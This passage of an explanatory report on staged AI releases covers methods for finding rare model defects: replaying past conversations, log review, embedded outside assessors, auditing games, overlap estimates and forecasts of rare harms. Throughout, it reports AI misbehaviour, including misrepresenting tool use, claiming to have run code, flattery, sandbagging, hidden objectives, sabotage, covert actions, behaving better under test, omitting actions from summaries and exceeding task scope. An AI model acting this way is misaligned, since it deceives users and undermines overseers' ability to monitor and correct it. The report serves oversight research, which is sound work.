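A developer with an existing product can test a new model on past conversations with its users. It selects conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details and deletes the last reply. The new model writes its own reply, and a grading model checks it for unwanted behaviour. Comparing the results with those for the old model's replies shows whether the behaviour has become more common.

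OpenAI described this method in December 2025 under the name *production evaluations*. OpenAI used it to discover that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A bug in training had rewarded superficial use of the tool. Because the sums were correct, users had no reason to complain, even though the model had misrepresented what it did.

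OpenAI later applied the method to agents by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and Sol. There was about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol. A preview could miss problems this rare if nobody checked the agents' work. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in the replay could still occur as often as once in about 18,000 similar tasks, even with a perfect monitor.

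Re-runs could also have helped with GPT-4o's flattery. A grader that scored flattery in old and new replies could have detected the problem without user complaints. But OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 did not measure flattery, so the company would first have had to think of measuring it.

The old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation and the new model writes only the last one, so a defect that builds up over several replies may not appear. Past conversations also contain few requests for abilities that earlier models lacked, and those abilities are often the reason for staging the release. When the conversation involves tools, someone has to simulate them, which makes the test somewhat artificial, as an audit is.

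The method is most useful just before a model's release to the general public, when the model is nearly final and the old traffic resembles the traffic it will receive. It's less useful before a specialised preview, because conversations with office workers are little help in predicting how penetration testers will use a hacking model.

### Reviewing usage logs

Once people are using a model, the developer can search the logs for harms that nobody reported. Reviewers first decide what a harm would look like in the logs. A program or another model then flags matching conversations and groups similar ones, and people read a sample of each group. If they find a real problem, they trace its cause and, where possible, warn those affected.

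In October 2025, OpenAI used this kind of analysis to estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Few people who feel attached to a model would report the attachment as a fault. The estimate depends on how OpenAI defined and detected attachment, and it does not show that ChatGPT caused the attachment.

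Agents' logs can show actions that the agents left out of their summaries. Once Anthropic began searching its test records, it found its models' three break-ins in about a day.

A thorough search for defects can take a lot of work. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside investigators had six days on site in total and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote that the agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The probability that a log review finds a given defect may therefore be well below 100%.

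Some harms do not appear in the logs. The records of the landlord's screening assistant show which applicants it marked down, but not whether they found another flat. Other evidence may be deleted before anyone looks for it. Anthropic said it would keep Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, whereas OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare incident. If Anthropic searched after eight weeks, the relevant records would be gone unless it had kept them for another reason.

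Log review is most useful from the first day of a preview, while a team can still read a meaningful share of the traffic. If each task takes three minutes to check, reviewing 1% of the 260,000 tasks in the illustrative preview takes 130 hours, while reviewing 1% of one day's public use, at 10 million tasks, takes 5,000 hours.

### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors are outside researchers who work within the developer's systems for weeks or months. They can combine the other methods, for example by reading training records, forming a suspicion and testing it on an unreleased model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such assessors in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

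#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October, a month before OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

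Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. These terms followed difficult negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, carrying a Reuters report, says both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

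METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators at the lowest level examine a narrow question and need that approval to publish. SecureBio is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

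METR published reviews of two other parts of that report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, so the reviews alone do not show how much the new access helped.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table is based on the announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on the assessors' own terms.

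| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
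| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, results and safety documents | No results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research has published the most detailed rules. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas to examine: whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can see relevant code and the rewards and reasoning from training runs, and can query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information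 if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad.

Apollo may hold substantive discussions only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo with a concern, Apollo must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to criticise OpenAI in confidence may therefore say nothing. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, also pointed out that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might mention a problem that never reaches a formal document.

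The publication rules cover disagreements between OpenAI and Apollo. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learned only from an employee once OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can say so. Apollo's published terms and the news reports mention no outside arbiter, so readers have to judge any dispute without seeing the evidence.

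#### The dispute over Apollo's access

One such disagreement became public in early December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That part was reinforcement learning. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access. Chen said that the assessors had access to the company's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

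The two accounts may be partly compatible. Chen was describing *initial* access, and the plan has two stages, so OpenAI may intend to open more later. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. But access to one training run, however large, would not let Apollo check whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use, which is one of the claims it set out to assess. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

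#### Whether assessors can delay a release

None of the terms published by Anthropic or OpenAI gives an assessor the power to delay a release. Assessors can warn the company privately and publish what they find, which may be enough if the finding is serious. But a model could be released before Apollo's four months are over. If they had begun on the day of the announcement, they would end in mid-March 2027, whereas GPT-5.6 and Argon each went from preview to public release in 13 days.

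The four assessments are also only indirectly related to the release decision. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, is more directly related because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its release decisions. A developer could make an assessment affect promotion by including it in the exit condition and waiting for the result.

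### Objections to relying on searches

#### Testers can share blind spots

VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as writing that "No single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone." Adding a second team helps less if it thinks like the first. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo had worked with OpenAI on tests for hidden misalignment before it became an assessor. Their experience makes them better at finding the defects they know about, but it may also lead several companies to overlook the same defect.

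Teams that develop their tests separately can reduce the problem. In their 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models, so each model faced scenarios that its own developer had not written. Bounties bring in people with other backgrounds, and logs contain requests that no tester would think of. None of these methods helps if everyone overlooks the same kind of harm. If the bank asks clerks, outside experts and an auditor model to look only for leaked account numbers, all of them may miss a letter that gives bad advice about debt.

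#### Models can behave differently when tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a training method reduced the rate of *covert actions* in its o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results.

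Re-runs reduce this problem because they use real users' requests, and log review avoids it where the model was doing real work. But log review can find a harmful action only after the model has taken it. If a developer distrusts its tests because of this problem, that is a better reason to run a small preview with close log review than to skip the tests.

#### The developer chooses the scope

The company that wants to release the model also decides who may examine it and what they may see. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Anthropic chose METR, and METR does not answer to a public authority as those inspectors do.

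Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest ordinary precautions, such as logging file access and giving each evaluator only the information the task requires. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

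Apollo's right to describe its limits only partly solves the problem. If Apollo writes that it never saw the records of internal use, nobody can cite its report as evidence about internal use. But the disclosure doesn't uncover any defects those records might show. Assessors could learn more if they could draw a random sample from all of a model's records, with only narrow exclusions, because the developer could not steer them away from awkward records without their knowledge.

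#### More findings can mean more searching

To compare the old and new assistants fairly, the bank should count the faults found in the first 10 hours of testing each one, with equally skilled testers and the same access. Suppose its testers found 5 faults in the old assistant in 10 hours and 20 in the new one in 200 hours. The new assistant looks four times worse by total faults, but it was tested for 20 times as long. Its faults per hour are five times lower, but that comparison is also unfair because testers usually find the easy faults first and then slow down.

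METR found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and METR and Redwood found several in OpenAI's that summer. These results don't show which company has better monitoring, because the testers spent different amounts of effort on different systems. If the press or regulators treated more findings as proof of a worse product, companies would have a reason to search less for vulnerabilities.

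A developer can publish the hours testers spent, the access they had and the methods they used along with the findings, which helps others estimate what the search missed. But it cannot use its diligence to excuse a serious defect. Even if testers needed 200 hours to find a way for an agent to escape its monitors, the developer still needs to fix the flaw.

### Which methods find which defects

The table rates how well each method finds the six kinds of defect that users rarely report. "Good" means the method can often reveal the defect if the searchers think to look for it, "fair" means it can in some cases, and "poor" means it seldom will. The ratings are judgements based on how the methods work, and those for embedded assessors assume tasks like those OpenAI announced in November.

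| Defect | Expert red teaming | Bounties | Automated auditing | Re-runs | Log review | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible errors | Fair, within the testers' field | Poor | Poor, if the judge shares the error | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Behaviour the user likes | Fair | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Harm to third parties | Good for break-ins, fair otherwise | Fair, if the bounty covers it | Fair | Fair | Fair; the effects are often outside the logs | Fair, mainly in internal use |
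| The user's own misuse | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair; misusers disguise their requests | Poor |
| Delayed harm | Fair, for causes visible now | Poor | Poor | Fair, for causes visible now | Fair, while the records last | Poor |
| Actions the agent misdescribes | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Good, if the logs include every action | Good |

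## Measuring how much a search would have found

A developer whose search found nothing needs to know how often that search finds defects that exist. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that its assistant leaks account numbers, and an outside reviewer looks for the defect without finding it. If her search had a 75% chance of catching the defect, the probability that it exists falls to 20%. If her search had only a 10% chance of catching it, the probability falls only to 47%, so the bank has learned almost nothing.

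### Planted defects

The bank can test its reviewers by slipping 20 letters with leaked account numbers into the pile they check. If they find 15, their estimated detection rate is 75%. Because 20 letters is a small sample, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 51% to 91%. Reviewers with a true detection rate of 51% would still find 15 or more of the 20 about 2.5% of the time, and reviewers with a true rate of 91% would find 15 or fewer about as often. If the bank planted 200 letters and the reviewers found 150, the interval would narrow to roughly 68% to 81%.

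Software developers can do the same with security flaws. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes planting vulnerabilities in a program to measure the rate at which its testers find them. The number planted in one place can affect the result, at least when the reviewer is a language model. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of planted vulnerabilities when each file contained one, but 39% when each contained nine. Models tended to stop after finding a few. The bank should therefore spread its planted leaks about as thinly as it expects real ones to occur.

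Planted letters measure how well reviewers read records, but to measure how well auditors examine a model, a developer has to plant a defect in a copy of the model that it never releases. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it.

### Auditing games

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training in ways its developers did not intend). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%, and that rate is for one model with one hidden objective.

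To run a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flatter the user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

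The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. Some tools made the agent perform worse because it followed false leads or relied on the tool's output instead of exploring.

These averages conceal large differences between behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users' mistakes in only 17. When it could also read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it identified the concern for animals in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor who had measured detection only on animal welfare would therefore have chosen chat alone, which was the worse option for detecting deference.

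A detection rate is also incomplete without a false alarm rate, since an auditor who flags every model will catch every bad one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for both kinds of mistake. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models.

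The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a developer measuring dangerous abilities.

Anthropic has tested its own methods with better results. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic's auditing agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours in 2025, a result compatible with a true detection rate of 35% to 93%. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither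 of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and detecting three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%.

Prompting may miss a behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours that appeared only when the model's instructions suggested that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. The researchers then trained each model on blatant examples of the behaviour, changing only a small share of its weights. The models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than the controls. Auditors can use this method without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but they need a rough guess at what the behaviour is in order to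 supply the examples.

### Overlap between independent teams

Without planting defects, a developer can also estimate how many its testers missed. It asks two teams to search the same version of the model separately and compares their lists. For example, one team might find 30 defects and the other 40, with 20 on both lists.

The second team found 20 of the first team's 30 defects, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all defects, its 40 findings are two-thirds of the total, which must be 60. In general, when the teams find *a* and *b* defects with *m* in common, the estimated total is:

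*N* ≈ *ab*/*m* = 30 × 40 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 different defects, leaving an estimated 10 unfound. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and with lists of this size the total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

This estimate is known as the Lincoln index. *Vulnerability Forecasting* explains that a company can obtain it by having one team review its code, leaving the flaws in place, and checking which of them a second team also finds. The estimate applies only to that version of the code, and a team that keeps changing the program may add flaws faster than anyone removes them. An AI developer would also have to wait for both teams to finish before fixing anything, which is easier during internal use than after a public launch.

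The calculation assumes that a defect found by one team is no easier for the other to find than any other defect. This assumption tends to fail when the testers have similar training. Suppose the bank's assistant has another 40 defects that neither team would recognise, such as letters with bad advice about debt. The teams still list 30 and 40 defects with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. But the true total is now 100, which leaves 50 defects unfound instead of 10.

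The estimate can be far too low even when each team has some chance of finding every defect. If two teams each find 80% of 100 easy defects and 10% of 100 hard ones, each team finds 90 defects on average, and 65 of these are found by both (64 easy and one hard). The formula then gives a total of about 125 defects. The teams have found 115, so the estimate implies that about 10 remain, but the true number is 85. The overlap is large mostly because both teams found the easy defects, so it is not good evidence of a thorough search.

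The index is too high when the teams specialise in different problems. If one looks for jailbreaks and the other for bad financial advice, they may share only five findings, and with lists of 30 and 40 the index would be 240 defects. The developer also has to decide when two findings count as the same defect, which is hard for jailbreaks that differ only in wording. The index is most useful as a warning. If two similar teams looked for the same things but share few findings, many defects probably remain. A large overlap is reassuring only if the teams were different enough to have different blind spots.

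### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Some behaviour is so rare that no search of practical size would find it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behaviour from near misses. A language model's answers vary at random, so a prompt it refuses once may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. It measures how close a prompt came to causing a failure, even if none occurred in the test.

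The method estimates the elicitation probability for each test prompt, takes the ten highest and extends their trend to a larger number of prompts. Let *p*(*n*) be the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds, roughly the worst to expect among *n* prompts. Jones and colleagues transform each probability into the score −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores will often rise in a straight line against ln *n*. This is equivalent to:

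−ln *p*(*n*) = *Cn*^(−*k*)

The constants *C* and *k* come from fitting the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln *p* by the same factor.

As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

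| Number of prompts | Forecast chance that the worst prompt produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would have seen no harmful answer, but could have predicted that a million prompts would include at least one that fairly often produces a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

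The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% would have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny, so such errors matter less than they seem to. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

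A day of public use is 38 times the size of the illustrative preview, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. A year is about 14,000 times the size of the preview, beyond that range's limit of three orders of magnitude. They assumed that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

#### Later tests of the method

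In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users. They measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They attribute this to a rare kind of prompt that later use can contain but the test set lacks. The ten highest scores then come only from ordinary prompts, so the line fitted to them does not account for the dangerous ones. A preview would have the same problem if its vetted defenders never behaved like fraudsters. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, which reduced the error in their experiments.

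Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model would need. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, collect those answers and correct for the steering. If the steered copy gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method requires access to the model's weights.

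They also showed how much ordinary testing can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once and set to always choose its most likely words. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Their estimates predicted the worst case well on prompts held back from the analysis, but this was a fairly easy test because those prompts were mostly rewordings of requests the analysis had already covered.

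*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model generates excessively long or repetitive text, using only the model's answers. The method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those prompts produces a much longer one, the chance of the much longer answer is one in 100. But the prompts come from an artificial source, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

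#### Checking a forecast after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of model misbehaviour with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, re-ran past ChatGPT conversations with new models to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

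The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browsing tool as a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. For this behaviour, a simulated conversation therefore provided about a twentieth as much evidence as a real one. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. A developer cannot apply the rule of three to millions of simulated tasks without checking for this kind of error.

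### The preview recalculated

In the illustrative preview, users carried out 260,000 tasks without reporting an incident. With 5% of incidents reported, the upper bound was about 2,300 incidents a day after promotion. Now suppose that reviewers check every task, catch 75% of incidents and also find none. The bound on the incident rate becomes:

3/(260,000 × 0.75) ≈ one incident in 65,000 tasks

At 10 million tasks a day, this bound is about 154 incidents a day. It is 15 times lower because the detection probability is 15 times higher. Perfect reviewers would lower it only to 115, so a developer that wants a bound of ten a day would need to search more tasks as well as have better reviewers.

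The 75% detection rate is an estimate from 20 planted incidents, and its 95% interval runs from 51% to 91%. The upper bound would be 226 a day if reviewers catch 51% of incidents and 127 if they catch 91%. A cautious developer would use 226. Even that bound could be too low up to 7.5% of the time, with 5% coming from the rule of three and 2.5% from the estimated detection rate.

Reviewing all 260,000 tasks at three minutes each takes 13,000 hours, or about a year of work for seven people. If reviewers read a random tenth of the tasks, they catch only 7.5% of all incidents, and the bound rises to about 1,500 a day. An automated monitor can read every task, but the developer then has to plant incidents to test it and have people check what it flags. If it wrongly flags 1% of tasks, reviewers will have 2,600 false alarms to read.

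Reviewers who check everything are also more likely to find something. If they find three incidents, the bound is about 400 a day, less than a fifth of the bound from a preview with no reports. But a serious incident among the three could still rule out a wider release.

### Why planted defects may be easier to find

The figure of 154 depends on the assumption that reviewers find real incidents as often as planted ones. They may find planted ones more often, because people can plant only the kinds of incidents they can imagine, and reviewers may well imagine the same kinds. Reviewers may also read more carefully than usual when they know they are being tested.

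Planting a defect in a model can itself leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training makes a small change to a model that auditors can detect, whereas a defect that arises in ordinary training may be more diffuse. In their own results, the agent's success rate varied greatly with the training method. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group future models will resemble more closely.

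Planted defects can also be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing, where auditors might have noticed. Planting also sometimes fails. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, and only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour. If an auditor misses a behaviour that is barely present, the search seems less effective than it is.

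The table shows how the bound changes if reviewers catch fewer real incidents than planted ones.

| Share of real incidents caught | Upper bound per day after promotion |
|---|---|
| 75% | 154 |
| 50% | 231 |
| 25% | 462 |
| 10% | 1,150 |
| 5% | 2,300 |

If reviewers catch real incidents a third as often as planted ones, the true bound is three times the calculated one. If they catch 5% of real incidents, the review adds no more than the user reports did.

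Real past defects make a better test than invented ones. Williams and colleagues showed that their audit would have revealed the calculator habit before GPT-5.1's release, but they already knew about the habit when they checked. Kane and colleagues tested their training method on a habit that nobody had planted, the tendency of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim that it had run code when it had not. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable weights, the model showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as after full training and picked up neither of two unrelated behaviours. A developer could collect such cases from its own and other companies' incidents and give them to reviewers who have not seen them.

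Reviewers would need to be tested separately on planted cases of each kind of harm. Small tests provide little certainty, since reviewers who find all five planted cases may still miss half of the real ones.

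## Deciding whether to widen, hold or withdraw access

At the end of a stage, a developer can widen access, hold the model at its current stage, or withdraw it, based on test results, incident reports, a count of tasks and perhaps an estimate of how much its reviewers miss. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move to external use. OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But the scheme treats all external use as one stage, so it doesn't specify what a developer should check before extending access from selected customers to everyone.

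### The steps of a decision

The following procedure would suit any promotion, including that one.

1. Check each exit condition against the evidence. A near miss counts as a failure unless someone overrides it and publishes the reason.
2. List what has changed since the tests: the model, its safeguards, its tools, its users. For each change, repeat the affected tests or explain why the old results still hold.
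3. State the largest harm that the evidence still allows, separately for each kind of harm.
4. Choose a next step small enough to make that harm tolerable.
5. Fix the rollback triggers before any new user gets access.
6. Record who decided, on what evidence, and who disagreed.

The response to a failed condition should depend on why it failed. If the bank's assistant fails because only 12 of the 50 clerks used it, the bank can hold it at this stage and wait for more letters. If it fails because a reviewer found a way to make it leak account numbers, the bank should probably withdraw it from the 50 clerks as well.

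The last step, recording the decision, matters because advisers and executives can disagree. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A record would show whether the leadership followed the advice, which courts may also want to know. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

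### How large the next step can be

Suppose a stage of *n* tasks ends without a reported incident. With detection probability *d*, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3/(*nd*) per task. If the next stage has *k* times as many tasks, the clean record is compatible with up to this many incidents in it:

*kn* × 3/(*nd*) = 3*k*/*d*

A tenfold step can bring up to 40 incidents if *d* is 75% and up to 600 if *d* is 5%. These limits are the same whether the clean first stage had 3,000 tasks or 3 million, because the number of tasks cancels out.

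| Size of the step (*k*) | Incidents still possible if *d* = 75% | Incidents still possible if *d* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 120 |
| 10 | 40 | 600 |
| 100 | 400 | 6,000 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 30,000 |

These are averages at the worst rate the rule of three allows, so they are limits rather than forecasts. They also depend on the rule's assumptions, especially that the new users do the same kinds of tasks as the old ones.

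The last row shows the step in the illustrative preview, from 260,000 tasks run by testers to 130 million run by the public over the next 13 days. The developer could instead take two tenfold steps of 13 days each and then a fivefold one. If every stage stayed clean and *d* were 75%, the limits would be 40, 40 and 20 incidents instead of 2,000, and the public would wait 26 days longer.

Rollback triggers can reduce the harm further. The developer receives its first report after 20 incidents on average if 5% of incidents reach it, and after one or two if 75% do. If reports arrive quickly, a developer that stops at the first one would usually stop long before the 600th incident. At the worst rate for *d* = 5%, a tenfold step spread over 13 days would cause roughly 46 incidents a day, so a ten-day delay in reporting would add about 460 incidents.

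To choose a step, the developer can turn the formula around. If it can tolerate *H* incidents, then:

*k* = *Hd*/3

The bank might accept 600 letters with a customer's title wrong, because the customer can point out the mistake and a clerk can apologise. It could then send ten times as many letters in the next stage, even if it learned of only 5% of such mistakes. It might accept at most eight letters that leak account numbers, in which case it could double the number of letters if *d* is 75%. If *d* is 5%, *k* is only 0.13, so the evidence would not justify even another stage of the same size. The bank would need to detect a larger share of the leaks or have some other reason to think they are rare.

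No feasible stage is large enough to show that the risk of catastrophic harm is acceptably low. If a developer will accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe in the first 13 days of public use, and would certainly notice one, it would need a stage of 39 billion tasks without a catastrophe. That would take the 1,000 testers more than 5,000 years. The developer therefore has to base the case for release on tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or on safeguards that skilled attackers have failed to break. A restricted stage can still help show whether the monitors and filters work in practice.

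OpenAI chooses which dangerous capabilities to track partly by whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", in which case a rollback would come too late.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on telling the user what work it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, and it tended to go beyond its task without asking.

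Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models. This may be connected to its failure to stay within scope, because a model that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle has more chances to overstep.

This decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, because the company gave up a major launch shortly before its developer conference. Outsiders can learn little from it about the threshold for release, since the news reports give no score for either failure and no passing score. OpenAI had not said whether the model could ever meet its requirements, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), or whether it would keep testing the model internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model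 over safety worries*.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra together with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's summary of what OpenAI found:

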